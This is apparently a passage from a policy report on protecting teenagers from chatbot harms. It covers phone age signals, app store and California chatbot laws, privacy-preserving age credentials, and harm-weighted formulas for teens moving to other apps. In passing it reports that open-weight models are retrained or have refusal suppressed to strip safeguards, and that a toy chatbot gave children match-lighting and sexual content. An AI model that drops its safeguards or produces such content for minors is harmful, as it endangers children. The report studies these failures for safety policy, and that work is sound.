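KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* found that most of the 11 popular apps it tested handled explicit subjects such as sexual abuse but did worse with grooming and growing attachment. The apps failed in 47% of 1,144 conversations. Their filters, policies and parental controls made them look safer than they were in conversation, so a parent who checks only the settings may overestimate how safe an app is.

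### Other companies, altered models and borrowed models

A model-level safeguard applies to everyone who uses that model, but it doesn't affect other companies' models. If OpenAI trains its model to refuse romantic role-play with all users, that doesn't change what Replika's model will write.

Some developers release their model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download these open-weight models and retrain them to comply with every request, or find and suppress the internal pattern associated with refusal. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that had their safeguards removed between January 2024 and March 2026.

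*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. It also describes a partial defence, in which developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In one study, this made a model more than ten times as resistant to later training on biological hazards. The method would probably work less well for romantic role-play, because a model can learn to write romance from ordinary novels.

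Few teenagers are likely to alter a model themselves, but a companion site can offer them one that has already been altered. In late 2025, all of Chub AI's models were versions that outsiders had retrained and shared, as were about 15% of Character.AI's and 17% of Nomi's. Outsiders may retrain a model for harmless reasons, such as improving its storytelling. But Chub AI and Nomi didn't check messages and replies on every model they used, so a child could chat with some models without those checks.

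An app can also run on another company's model and give it extra instructions. The teddy bear Kumma used an OpenAI model, yet it told researchers how to find and light matches and talked about sex at length. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended the toy's maker after the consumer group PIRG publicised these responses. Futurism reports that PIRG later applied for developer access at five AI companies, and only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build or whether it was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot for a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

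Extra instructions can make a model safer too, as the teen prompt did in the SAFE-Teen test. OpenAI publishes safety policies that other developers can build into their products. Developers who already care about safety are the most likely to use them, and teenagers looking for unrestricted role-play will tend to choose apps without them.

### What strict limits cost adults

Applying every limit meant for teenagers to all users would affect far more adults than minors. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that age prediction catches 90 of them while wrongly restricting 45 adults. A universal ban on romantic role-play would cover the 10 missed minors but also restrict the other 855 adults, or about 85 adults for each extra minor. Many of those adults would never notice, but those who wanted romantic role-play would lose it with no way to appeal.

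Limits on information could hurt people of any age. ITIF warns that companies facing vague legal duties may overcorrect and make it harder for everyone to find help with mental health, eating disorders or sexuality. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes training the model to give a partial or general answer, rather than refuse, where details could be unsafe. An adult worried about a friend's drug use would still learn something useful.

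Universal limits may also lead adults to switch chatbots, though nobody seems to have measured how many do. Some users left Character.AI over its content filters before it restricted minors. Companies may even help users get round a limit. Chub AI blocked explicit characters for everyone in Australia in July 2025, but some users who searched for them saw a message that ended "Please use a VPN".

If many adults moved to companion apps, the apps would have more to spend on better characters and advertising, which could make them more attractive to teenagers too. A universal ban on role-play could therefore stop Leah from getting round the limit on ChatGPT but also improve the apps she could switch to.

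## Age signals from devices and app stores, and who must check

A chatbot company can restrict only its own service, but Leah's phone runs nearly every app she might switch to. If the phone passed her age to all of those apps, each company could treat her as a minor without guessing her age, and her parents could keep some apps off the phone.

### How an age signal travels

An age signal is a message in which a phone's operating system or app store gives an app the user's age band. During the setup of Leah's phone, for example, her mother enters a birth date or a company checks a document, and the operating system works out which band the date falls in. California's version has four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. When Leah installs and opens a chatbot app, the app requests her band and the phone returns "13 to 15". The chatbot company attaches that band to her account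 and turns on teen mode.

A California law makes this sequence compulsory from January 2027. Developers will have to request the signal, and the law will then treat them as knowing the user's age range (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A company that received "13 to 15" for Leah couldn't later argue that it thought she was 22.

Apple and Google already have interfaces that give apps a user's age range. With Apple's Declared Age Range, introduced in 2025, an app specifies age cutoffs, such as 13 and 18, and receives a range instead of a birth date. A parent can decide whether the phone shares a child's range. Google's Play Age Signals gives apps an age range and shows whether a parent supervises the account.

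Parents can also block apps themselves. Google Family Link and Apple Screen Time let them restrict downloads, filter content and set time limits. Such controls work without telling the service how old the user is (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*). If Leah switches to another app, an age signal protects her only if that app's developer acts on it, whereas a block works even if the developer would ignore the signal.

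### What a phone can close

The table assumes that Leah's mother entered the right age and that the chatbot company acts on the signal.

| What Leah tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Opens a second account in the same app with a false birth year | The phone sends the same band, so the new account also gets teen mode |
| Uses the app without signing in | The app can still request her band |
| Logs in as her brother on her own phone | The phone indicates a minor and the account an adult, so the company must decide which to follow |
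| Installs a companion app | A parent can refuse the download, but otherwise the result depends on the developer |
| Opens the chatbot's website in a browser | The app signal doesn't cover this |
| Borrows the family laptop or an old phone | Any signal describes that device's main user |
| Installs software from outside the app store | The store's own check never takes place |

The approach in the first row improves the most on account-level safeguards. A new account has almost no history from which to predict an age, but the phone can send Leah's age band the first time she opens the app. A VPN also doesn't help her much to avoid the check. Lueks and colleagues note that moving an Apple or Google account to another country is much harder than using a VPN to visit a pornography site.

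Companion apps are harder to control. In February 2026 Apple told developers that people in Australia, Brazil and Singapore would have to be confirmed as adults before downloading apps rated 18+. But a store that relies on ratings will let a 13-year-old download a romantic chatbot rated for that age, and the ratings are based largely on developers' answers to a questionnaire. Requiring a parent to approve every download avoids this problem if the parent looks at what the app does.

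### What it leaves open

App store age checks can miss small companion services, many of which are websites that a teenager can use without installing anything. Shared devices are another gap, because AB 1856, a California bill on age signals, defines a signal as the age band of a device's primary user (LegiScan, *California AB1856*, 2026). A tablet shared by a father and three children would have one band for all four. The bill's definition of an app store also excludes platforms for extensions and add-ons that run only inside another program, so a chatbot built into a browser extension might never receive a signal.

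Someone may also enter the wrong age. Lueks and colleagues stress that a child needs only one older person, not necessarily a parent, to pass the check for them, and the phone then stores the result. An adult can also set up a phone as their own and hand it over. Parents sometimes help children get around age restrictions, as some did with Australia's age limit for social media.

Because of these gaps, an age signal that is correct on most teenagers' phones could still miss most of their chatbot use. As an invented example, suppose that 80 of 100 teenagers have a phone with the right age on it, and that 70% of their chatbot use takes place in apps. Even if every developer acted on the signal, it would cover only 56% of the group's use. If the restricted teenagers then moved half of their app use to a browser, coverage would fall to 28%.

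Parental controls also depend on parents taking an interest and knowing how to use them. Lueks and colleagues add that these tools work better on phones and tablets than on desktop computers and game consoles. A teenager with inattentive parents may have both an unrestricted phone and more reason to confide in a chatbot.

### Checks by each service, by the device or with a credential

Lueks and colleagues compare three ways a company can get proof of age. It can rely on a signal from the user's phone, check each user itself (usually through an outside firm), or accept a reusable credential. A credential is a digital proof that a bank, government or age-checking firm issues once and the user stores and shows to many services.

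| | Check by each service | Signal from the device | Reusable credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the check happens | Just before access | Once, when someone sets up the device | Once, when the issuer grants it |
| What the service receives | A result from the firm that checked | An age claim it can't verify | A cryptographic proof |
| Who learns where the user goes | Usually the firm that checked | Nobody new | Nobody new, if the design is good |
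| How often an older friend must help | Every time, unless the service stores the result | Once | Once |

Checking age at every visit is the worst arrangement for privacy, but it is the hardest for a minor to get around with a friend's help, because the friend has to be there each time. That advantage disappears when the service stores the result on an account, as ChatGPT does. An adult who verifies through Persona still loses some privacy to a separate check, and anyone who later borrows the account is treated as a verified adult.

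Stronger cryptography doesn't stop a friend from passing an age check on a minor's behalf. A credential can prove that an adult passed the check, but not that the same adult is now typing. Lueks and colleagues think only continuous inference from behaviour might detect that a device or account has changed hands. Age prediction could therefore still identify Leah as a minor on a phone registered to her father, but only if the company kept running it after receiving an "18 or over" signal.

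The review recommends parental controls first, then checks on the device, and then credentials with strong privacy protection. It argues that children can get round intrusive and unintrusive methods equally well, so we should accept a slightly less reliable method if it does much less damage. This argument is strong when applied to pornography sites, where a VPN defeats almost any check that applies only in some places. It is weaker for teen mode, which a VPN doesn't defeat, so a stricter check might catch more teenagers there than the review's reasoning suggests.

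Lueks and colleagues also make an exception to their ranking where criminal law forbids giving certain material to minors. They consider a credential the minimum in such cases, because parental controls give the service no assurance that anyone checked the user's age.

### The privacy objection

To identify the minors on its service, a company has to learn something about the adults too. An adult who wants to ask a chatbot about an abortion or a debt may not want to show a passport first. Even if the firm that checks the passport deletes it, the user has to trust that it did. Lueks and colleagues warn that websites that never needed accounts may start requiring them to spare users a tiresome age check at every visit.

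The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposes California's signal law for such reasons. In *A.B. 1043’s Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone*, Tsukayama (2026) argues that legislators can address many of the harms without giving up people's privacy and free-speech rights. The dispute continued over AB 1856, which amends that law. In July 2026, legislators removed some of the bill's language. In *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*, Alajaji (2026) writes that this language could have added to the threats people face "just to browse the internet".

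That concession is a problem for anyone worried about displacement, because the browser is one of the main ways around an age signal. Closing that route would mean extending signals to ordinary web browsing, where they would affect the most adults.

Some people can't easily pass a document check. Lueks and colleagues cite estimates that 11% of American adults and 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds have no driving licence or similar photo ID. This is less of a problem for minors with teen mode, because they don't have to prove anything to get the restricted version. But an 18-year-old without a licence could have trouble proving their age to leave teen mode.

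### The cryptographic reply

Cryptographers have an answer to part of the objection. Suppose Leah's older cousin gets a credential from her bank, which already knows her birth date. When a chatbot company asks for her age, her phone creates a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she holds a valid credential for someone over 18 without revealing her name, birth date or anything else.

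A private credential needs three properties. Selective disclosure lets a user show that she is over 18 without revealing the rest of the document. Issuer unlinkability prevents the issuer, such as a bank, from finding out where she uses the credential, so it doesn't learn, for example, that she visits a gambling site. Verifier unlinkability prevents services from recognising her by her proofs and building a profile of her.

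Not every system on offer has all three properties. A simpler design gives the user a batch of single-use tokens, each certifying that she is an adult. If she uses each token once, services can't link her visits to one another. But the issuer knows which tokens it gave her, so if a service passed one back, the issuer could tell where she had been. Lueks and colleagues report that the small European age wallet on trial in five member states doesn't guarantee unlinkability. In 2025 Google proposed a method that works directly from the data in a modern passport or identity card, but it is highly complex and relies on very recent cryptography that other researchers had not yet checked. The review therefore recommends that legislators require the properties themselves, because a general duty of "privacy by design" leaves room for systems that track people.

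Cryptography is a good answer to the fear that age checks create a record of what people read, but it doesn't help people without documents or stop a government from extending the checks. A system that can prove age could also prove nationality or residence status, and a legislature could restrict pages on reproductive health to adults.

Strong privacy can also make borrowed credentials harder to detect. If a chatbot company can't recognise a credential it has seen before, it may not notice that one 19-year-old's credential has opened accounts for half a class. Designers can limit how often someone uses a credential, but the limit has to allow for an adult with several devices.

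### Laws that put the duty in different places

Legislators disagree about who should have to check. Ma and colleagues observe that recent laws regulate different parts of the same process.

| Who has the duty | Example | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | Texas, Utah and Louisiana | Verify ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app |
| Operating systems | California's AB 1043 | Ask for the user's age at set-up and send apps an age band, from January 2027 |
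| Chatbot companies | California's SB 243 and SB 1119 | Protect minors who use companion chatbots |
| Several layers, under separate codes | Australia | Duties for companion chatbots, app stores and device makers |
| Several layers, linked together | China | One switch puts the phone, its app store and its apps into minors' mode |

Utah passed the first of the American app store laws in March 2025, but the Texas law has had the most attention in court. A district judge blocked it as unconstitutional in December 2025. The federal appeals court then paused that ruling because it expected the state to succeed on appeal, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*. On 6 July 2026 the Supreme Court declined to block enforcement, as ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026) reports. Justice Samuel Alito's two one-sentence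 orders let Texas enforce the law during the litigation without settling whether it is constitutional.

The plaintiffs argue that the law limits minors' access to protected speech, including news and educational material. Texas replies that otherwise a child with a phone can download almost anything and agree to the sale of their data without a parent knowing.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court voted six to three in June 2025 to uphold another Texas law, which requires age checks for pornography. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) explains the Court's two-part test. The government's aim must be harder to achieve without the law, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. An app store law seems more likely to fail the second part because it covers news and weather apps as well as adult ones. That breadth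 also makes it better at preventing displacement, since a teenager who switches apps faces the same check again. A narrower law covering only companion chatbots would be easier to defend in court but also easier for a teenager to avoid.

### California's rules for chatbots

California already had a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in force since January 2026. When a company knew that a user was a minor, it had to disclose that the user was talking to AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Because these duties applied only when the company knew, companies had a reason not to ask users their age. A developer who collected no ages, like the founder of OpenCharacter, could say he didn't know of any minors.

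The newer law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, removes that excuse. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. A company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. For apps, companies will mostly use the phone's signal to determine age. For browsers, a company must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The state attorney general's proposed rules for this would accept an age estimate from the user's face, an identity document or a cryptographic proof, but not the user's own statement.

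So the law would be stricter in a browser than in an app. AB 1043 requires whoever sets up a device to state an age, and an app can rely on the resulting age band. If Leah typed the same false birth date into a chatbot's website, the company couldn't accept it. This would partly close the browser gap, but it would require the checks that privacy groups dislike.

Most of the law's other duties begin on 1 July 2027. Companies that admit minors will have to assess the risks of a new chatbot before releasing it and undergo independent audits. If a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide, they must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports default limits for children of one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, which parents can change.

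The defaults also turn off persistent memory, which would make companion chatbots that obey the law much less attractive to Leah. She might lose interest in companion chatbots altogether, but an app that ignored the law could still offer her a character with persistent memory.

Companies can avoid most of these duties by identifying minors and excluding them. They then have to check ages and publish how they do it, but they don't need a risk assessment or audit for children. Some companies, especially small ones, will probably find this cheaper than building a good teen mode. A law meant to make chatbots safer could therefore push some minors out of services that would otherwise have protected them.

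Adam's Law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, which probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. It exempts customer-service bots, certain bots in video games and stand-alone voice assistants. If game characters become good at conversation, minors could move to the exempt ones. Colorado's 2026 law is broader and requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI.

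### Two linked systems

Australia's rules for companion chatbots took effect in March 2026, and separate codes cover app stores and device makers. If a foreign developer ignores its duty, the app store may still keep a child from getting the app.

China links phones, app stores and apps more tightly. Guidelines issued by its internet regulator in 2024 describe a minors' mode that a parent turns on once for the phone, the app store and all participating apps, so a teenager who opens a different app stays in the same mode. But the system still depends on the parent turning it on, and a child could avoid it by using a grandparent's phone, just as a child can use a grandparent's account to get past China's gaming limits.

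### Who wants whom to check

Meta has argued for years that app stores should verify ages and ask parents to approve downloads, so that families do this once instead of in every app. Apple opposed the Texas bill in 2025, arguing that stores would have to collect sensitive information from everyone, including people who only wanted a weather app. Google objected that such laws would send children's ages to developers who didn't need them. Both companies preferred to share an age range with the apps that require it. Google, Meta and OpenAI all supported California's AB 1043, which requires an age signal but not a document check.

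These positions suit each company's interests. Meta has no major app store, so requiring stores to check ages would move most of the cost to Apple and Google. OpenAI would receive users' ages instead of having to guess them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Apple and Google, is one of the plaintiffs in Texas and calls the law overly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tech Group Urges High Court To Block Texas App Store Law*. Meta is still right that one check is less work for a family than ten, and Apple is right that a weather app doesn't need a user's passport.

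Child-safety groups have generally supported duties at more than one layer. Common Sense Media welcomed AB 1043 in *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections* (2025), and children's advocates also backed SB 1119, which the California Chamber of Commerce opposed. Ramokapane and colleagues object that such restrictions shift responsibility to children and their parents without changing the product's design. Adam's Law partly addresses this objection because it regulates how the chatbot behaves as well as who may use it.

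ITIF's child flag is a compromise, because parents would choose whether to set it. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content on flagged devices. Including websites would help with the browser problem. Adults would reveal nothing, because a device without the flag could belong to anyone. But services would treat children as adults if their parents didn't set the flag. California's approach should reach more of these children because nobody can skip the age question at set-up, although a child who sets up the phone alone can still lie.

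Both approaches would give Apple and Google more power. Lueks and colleagues still recommend device-based checks, but warn that companies which already hold people's identities could become the intermediaries for everyone's age information. AB 1856 would prohibit anyone from requesting a signal unless a law required it, which should limit how many companies collect ages. It would also exempt operating systems whose licences let people copy and modify them, such as most versions of Linux. The exemption protects volunteers who couldn't run an age-checking system, but it also means that teenagers who can install one of these operating systems could use a computer that sends no age signal.

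Dividing the work also makes it harder to say who should correct a mistake. Ma and colleagues found that research on age checks rarely identifies who is responsible when a system wrongly excludes a child, or what the child can do about it. Responsibility is just as unclear when a system wrongly lets a child in. If Leah's father gives her his old phone and forgets to change the birth date, the operating system passes on the age he entered, the store relies on it and the chatbot company receives "18 or over". Each company can blame another, and Leah keeps the adult version until someone in her family notices.

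## How to calculate the net effect

Every layer blocks some ways around a restriction and leaves others open. Judging a safeguard at any layer means weighing the harm it prevents on one service against the harm it adds on others. Criminologists have a standard way to do part of this calculation.

### The weighted displacement quotient

In *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, Bowers and Johnson (2003) introduced the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in crime nearby with the change in the place a project targeted. An evaluator counts crimes before and after the project in three areas: the treated area (A), the area where displacement seems most likely (B) and a control area that shows the general trend (C). Then:

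Quotient = (change in B/C) ÷ (change in A/C)

Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, reprint a guide to its values.

| Quotient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Benefits nearby exceed the direct benefit |
| Between 0 and 1 | Benefits spread, but by less than the direct benefit |
| 0 | Neither displacement nor diffusion |
| Between 0 and −1 | Displacement cancels part of the gain |
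| −1 | Displacement cancels the whole gain |
| Below −1 | Displacement exceeds the gain, so the project does more harm than good |

The adult-website study by Brown and colleagues gives a simple example. For every 100 hours initially spent on the sites, time on restricted sites fell from 50 to 30 and time on unrestricted sites rose from 50 to 60. These figures already allow for the general trend, so we can hold C at 100. B/C rises by 0.1 and A/C falls by 0.2, which gives a quotient of −0.5, meaning that half of the time lost from restricted sites moved to unrestricted ones.

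The control matters more for chatbots because their use is growing quickly. Suppose role-play falls from 100 hours to 90 on a restricted service and rises from 100 to 130 on its rivals. Among similar teenagers whom the safeguard didn't affect, it rises from 100 to 120. The restricted service is then 30 hours below the trend and its rivals are 10 above it, so the quotient is −0.33, which means a third of the blocked use moved. Without the control, the rivals would seem to have gained three times what the restricted service lost.

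The quotient is meaningful only if use of the restricted service falls relative to the control. If use rises on both the restricted service and its rivals, dividing one increase by the other gives a positive number, which looks like diffusion. Bowers and Johnson therefore attribute displacement to a project only when crime fell in the area it targeted.

The result also depends on the choice of B. Ratcliffe and Breen warn that too large an area includes crimes unrelated to displacement. For a chatbot safeguard, B is a list of alternative services. Listing only Gemini and Meta AI would leave out any move to companion apps, but listing every app with a chatbot would include so much unrelated use that ordinary growth could look like displacement.

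The quotient also doesn't show how much a safeguard achieved. If restricted use fell from 50 hours to 49 and other use rose from 50 to 50.5, the quotient would again be −0.5. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* therefore adds a total net effect, which is the fall in A plus the fall in B, after adjusting both for the trend in C. This is a reduction of 10 hours in every 100 for the adult websites (20 − 10) and half an hour in the smaller case (1 − 0.5).

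### Weighting each hour by its harm

Both measures count every hour equally, although an hour on another service may do more harm or less. Police statistics have the same problem. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* notes that the UK recorded 3,578,000 thefts and 729 homicides in a year. Another 500 homicides would do far more harm than another 500 thefts but would add the same number to the crime total.

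We can correct for this by multiplying each service's hours of use by its harm per hour, then adding the results to get total harm. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a National Academies chapter on tobacco policy, gives a similar formula by the drug-policy researchers MacCoun and Reuter, which multiplies the harm of each use by the number of uses per person and the number of people.

Suppose teenagers spend 1,000 hours a week on risky conversations with one chatbot, and each hour does 1 unit of harm. The company then introduces teen mode. All the figures are invented.

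| What happens to the hours | Hours | Harm per hour | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, in teen mode | 700 | 0.6 | 420 |
| Move to a companion app | 150 | 3 | 450 |
| Stop | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | | 870 |

Total harm falls by 13%, from 1,000 to 870. If each hour on the companion app caused 4 units of harm instead of 3, the total would be 1,020, slightly more than before the safeguard. The displacement quotient is −0.5 in both cases, because the restricted service loses 300 hours and the companion app gains 150.

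The break-even point is the harm per hour on the companion app at which the safeguard makes no difference to total harm. The hours in teen mode account for 420 units of harm, so the 150 hours that move to the companion app would have to add 580 units to bring the total back to 1,000. That is about 3.9 units per hour. The safeguard reduces harm if an hour on the companion app is less than about 3.9 times as harmful as an hour on the original chatbot.

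That threshold depends heavily on the share of departing hours that move elsewhere. In the next table, 700 hours stay in teen mode, and what happens to the other 300 varies.

| Hours that move | Hours that stop | Total harm if the app does 2 per hour | Total harm if it does 4 per hour | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 520 | 620 | 11.6 |
| 150 | 150 | 720 | 1,020 | 3.9 |
| 300 | 0 | 1,020 | 1,620 | 1.9 |

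Even a very harmful alternative changes total harm little if few teenagers switch to it, but an alternative twice as harmful is enough to cancel the gain if everyone who leaves switches.

Teenagers who get round teen mode also lower the break-even point. If 100 of the 700 remaining hours continued in the adult version, at 1 unit of harm each, the break-even point would fall from 3.9 to 3.6. If teen mode made conversations no safer, the break-even point would fall to 2. It is also 2 for adult websites, assuming that the hours left on the restricted sites are as harmful as before.

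Making a service safer can also change how many hours people use it. The National Academies' chapter cites research finding that drivers with better protection drove somewhat faster. One study found that airbags cut deaths by 14% to 26% overall, even though deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose. Parents who trust teen mode might similarly let their children use it for longer. In the first example, about 217 extra hours at 0.6 units each would cancel the gain of 130.

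### Two cases in which the substitute was worse

Restrictions on drugs show that a break-even point can matter in practice. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription opioid painkiller, changed its pills to make them harder to abuse. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states by how much OxyContin misuse they had beforehand. Misuse fell most where it had been highest, but heroin deaths also rose most in those states, and the evidence that opioid deaths fell overall was weaker. The Cato Institute's *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* concluded that users' switch to heroin had cancelled out the intended benefit.

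Limits on flavoured e-cigarettes may have had a similar effect. Friedman, Liber and colleagues (2024) analysed retail sales data in *E-cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales*. They found that shops sold 12 more cigarettes for every small e-cigarette pod they didn't sell because of the restrictions. Total harm would rise unless one pod does at least as much harm as 12 cigarettes. Sales data don't show who smoked the cigarettes, but sales also rose for brands disproportionately popular with underage smokers.

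Unlike opioids and nicotine, chatbots don't cause physical withdrawal, so a smaller share of users will probably switch. But a safeguard can reduce use of the restricted service as intended and still leave total harm unchanged or higher.

### New users spared and benefits lost

A calculation based on existing users leaves out people who never start. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new OxyContin pills might still be beneficial in the long run, because fewer people might begin to misuse them. Similarly, a new group of 13-year-olds starts using chatbots every year, and some who would have discovered romantic role-play on ChatGPT may now never try it.

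These teenagers could reverse the result. In the earlier case, total harm rises by 20 units, from 1,000 to 1,020. If the safeguard also prevents 100 hours of use a week among younger teenagers, at 1 unit an hour, the net effect is a reduction of 80 units. But if those teenagers instead spend 25 hours a week on the companion app, at 4 units an hour, the app causes them 100 units of harm, as much as they avoided, and the net effect is again an increase of 20.

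Lost benefits count against a safeguard. In one of the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, a user who had lost access for being a minor wrote, "The app helped me manage my mental health". *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of forums for parents and teenagers, describes a teenager who rehearsed small talk and flirting in a dating simulator and then felt less nervous in person.

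Suppose each hour on the original chatbot or the companion app also brings 0.3 units of benefit, an hour in teen mode brings 0.2, and stopping brings none. The original 1,000 hours brought 300 units of benefit. After the change, teen mode brings 140 and the companion app 45, so teenagers lose 115 units of benefit. Harm fell by 130 units in the first example, so the safeguard's net gain is only 15 units.

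An hour of chatbot use that stops, rather than moving elsewhere, may still have an effect, since the child could sleep more or become distressed. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child-safety experts evaluate chatbots, raises a related concern that a refusal may leave a child worse off even though it counts as safe in a test.

The safeguards also harm some adults. MacCoun and Reuter's framework covers harm to everyone, and the National Academies list a more intrusive state as a possible harm. The total should therefore include the harm to adults who have to show an identity document or lose a feature by mistake, though probably with much less weight than harm to a teenager in danger.

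### When a few teenagers face most of the danger

An average harm per hour can be badly misleading if the teenagers who switch aren't average. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 hours belong to casual users and do 0.5 units of harm each, while 100 belong to a small high-risk group and do 5.5 each. The total is still 1,000 units of harm. Teen mode again cuts an hour's harm by 40%, while moving to the companion app doubles it. As before, 700 hours stay, 150 move and 150 stop, and all the hours that stop belong to casual users.

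| Who moves | Harm from hours that stay | Harm from hours that move | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 casual hours | 510 | 150 | 660 |
| All 100 high-risk hours and 50 casual hours | 210 | 1,150 | 1,360 |

Total harm falls by 34% in the top row and rises by 36% in the bottom row, even though the same number of hours moved to the same app in both cases. A company that knew only how many hours had moved couldn't tell whether total harm had risen or fallen.

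There is some reason to expect the case in the bottom row. The National Academies cite a study of seat-belt laws which suggested that unsafe drivers may be the least likely to start wearing a belt. Use can also be very uneven. Among the devices in Brown and colleagues' data that visited any adult site, the heaviest-using third averaged 36.8 minutes a week, nearly 300 times the lightest third's average of 0.13 minutes.

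But the most vulnerable people don't always account for most of the harm. The same chapter reports that light drinkers account for almost half of the damage associated with alcohol because there are so many of them, even though each faces only a small or moderate risk. If chatbots do a little harm to millions of ordinary users, protecting those users could outweigh some losses among the few who switch. Whether that is acceptable is a moral question, since a net total lets slight gains for many people offset serious losses for a few. Reporting results for each group would at least show who gains and who loses.

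The net effect also depends on how concentrated the hours are. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggests that the same number of crimes may do less harm when they are spread over a larger area. The simple formula gives the same score to 150 hours spread over 150 teenagers and to 15 hours for each of 10 teenagers. The second case may do more harm, because those 10 teenagers could lose a lot of sleep and time with friends.

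### How to estimate the harm of an hour

Nobody has measured how much harm an hour with a chatbot does, but tests of chatbot replies offer a rough substitute. If harm were proportional to the failure rates that Mock and colleagues found (43.3% without the teen prompt and 24.9% with it), teen mode would reduce the harm per hour to about 0.57 of its level without the prompt, close to the 0.6 in the example. In Liao and colleagues' test, companion apps averaged about 2.5 times as many harmful behaviours per conversation as general assistants. Using 0.57 and 2.5 in the example would give a total of about 780, a fall of 22%.

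The answer could be the opposite for a teenager at risk of suicide. Mock and colleagues' teen prompt did not change how often models missed indirect signs of suicide risk, so an hour in teen mode might harm that teenager about as much as an ordinary hour. The break-even point would then be 2, and a companion app 2.5 times as harmful would exceed it. This comparison is more relevant because Liao and colleagues' figures come from simulated teenagers with suicidal thoughts. Parent alerts could still make teen mode safer than the prompt alone.

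The estimate also depends on how partly adequate replies are scored. With the teen prompt, failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but replies that only partly met the standard rose from 42% to 67%. The problem shrank by 72% if only failures count, but by 35% if each partly adequate reply counts as half a failure. Tests of up to 20 exchanges also cannot measure how months of nightly conversation affect a teenager.

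Criminologists have tried several ways to set the weights. *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights* (Wheeler, 2020) mentions police estimates of what crimes cost, surveys of how serious the public thinks crimes are, and sentencing data. Chatbot harms have no sentencing scale, and Sherman, who helped create the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, distinguishes the harm a crime causes from the punishment its offender deserves. Surveys of clinicians, parents and teenagers would therefore be the most natural source of weights. Wheeler notes that weights can also be negative, so researchers could include benefits in the same sum.

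Giving a serious outcome a large weight also magnifies the chance variation in its count. Suppose a study finds 100 fewer upsetting conversations, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance variation) of 20, and gives each a weight of 1. It also finds 5 fewer self-harm crises, with a standard error of 4, and gives each a weight of 50. The estimated gain is 100 + 250, or 350 units. But the standard error for the crises becomes 200 units, so the plausible range for the total runs from a loss of about 44 units to a gain of about 744, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from the crises. Wheeler advises leaving an outcome out of the sum if any of the counts is below five, however serious the outcome is. For a safeguard meant to prevent teenage suicides, that rule could exclude the outcome people care about most.

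### Whether unlike harms can share a scale

Many people will object that a suicide, a month of poor sleep and the loss of a comforting routine can't be converted into the same units. This is a serious objection, because equating a death with any number of bad nights looks arbitrary, and a company could choose weights that favour its product. Researchers can prevent such bias by fixing the weights before they see the results, but the weights could still be wrong.

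Even without explicit weights, a count of risky conversations gives each one equal weight, and a company that keeps or removes a safeguard has to accept some harms in exchange for others. It is better to report each outcome separately and combine outcomes only when they conflict. If crises, sexual role-play and sleep loss all decrease and teenagers lose little that they valued, no common scale is necessary.

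When outcomes conflict, a break-even calculation requires less agreement than a full set of weights. Suppose a safeguard prevents 200 nights of lost sleep but leads to two more episodes of serious self-harm. It does more harm than good if one episode is worse than 100 nights of lost sleep. People might agree that it is, even if they can't agree on exactly how much worse.

Someone who thinks that no amount of lost sleep could outweigh a death would compare deaths first and consider other harms only if deaths were equal. That rule avoids measuring deaths and other harms on a common scale, but deaths are so rare that a study of one safeguard usually couldn't show whether the safeguard had prevented any. The decision would then rest on less serious outcomes, or on crises that sometimes lead to death, and someone would still have to judge how much each of them matters.

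## What kind of study could settle the question

Nobody has measured how many teenagers restricted by a safeguard take their risky conversations elsewhere, who those teenagers are or how they fare afterwards. To answer these questions, a study would have to follow the same teenagers across every service they use and compare them with similar teenagers whom the safeguard didn't affect.

### Following teenagers instead of accounts

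A company can't tell from its own logs what a teenager does on other services. Pooling several companies' logs would help only if the companies could tell which accounts belonged to the same person, which is hard when teenagers give false names and birth dates.

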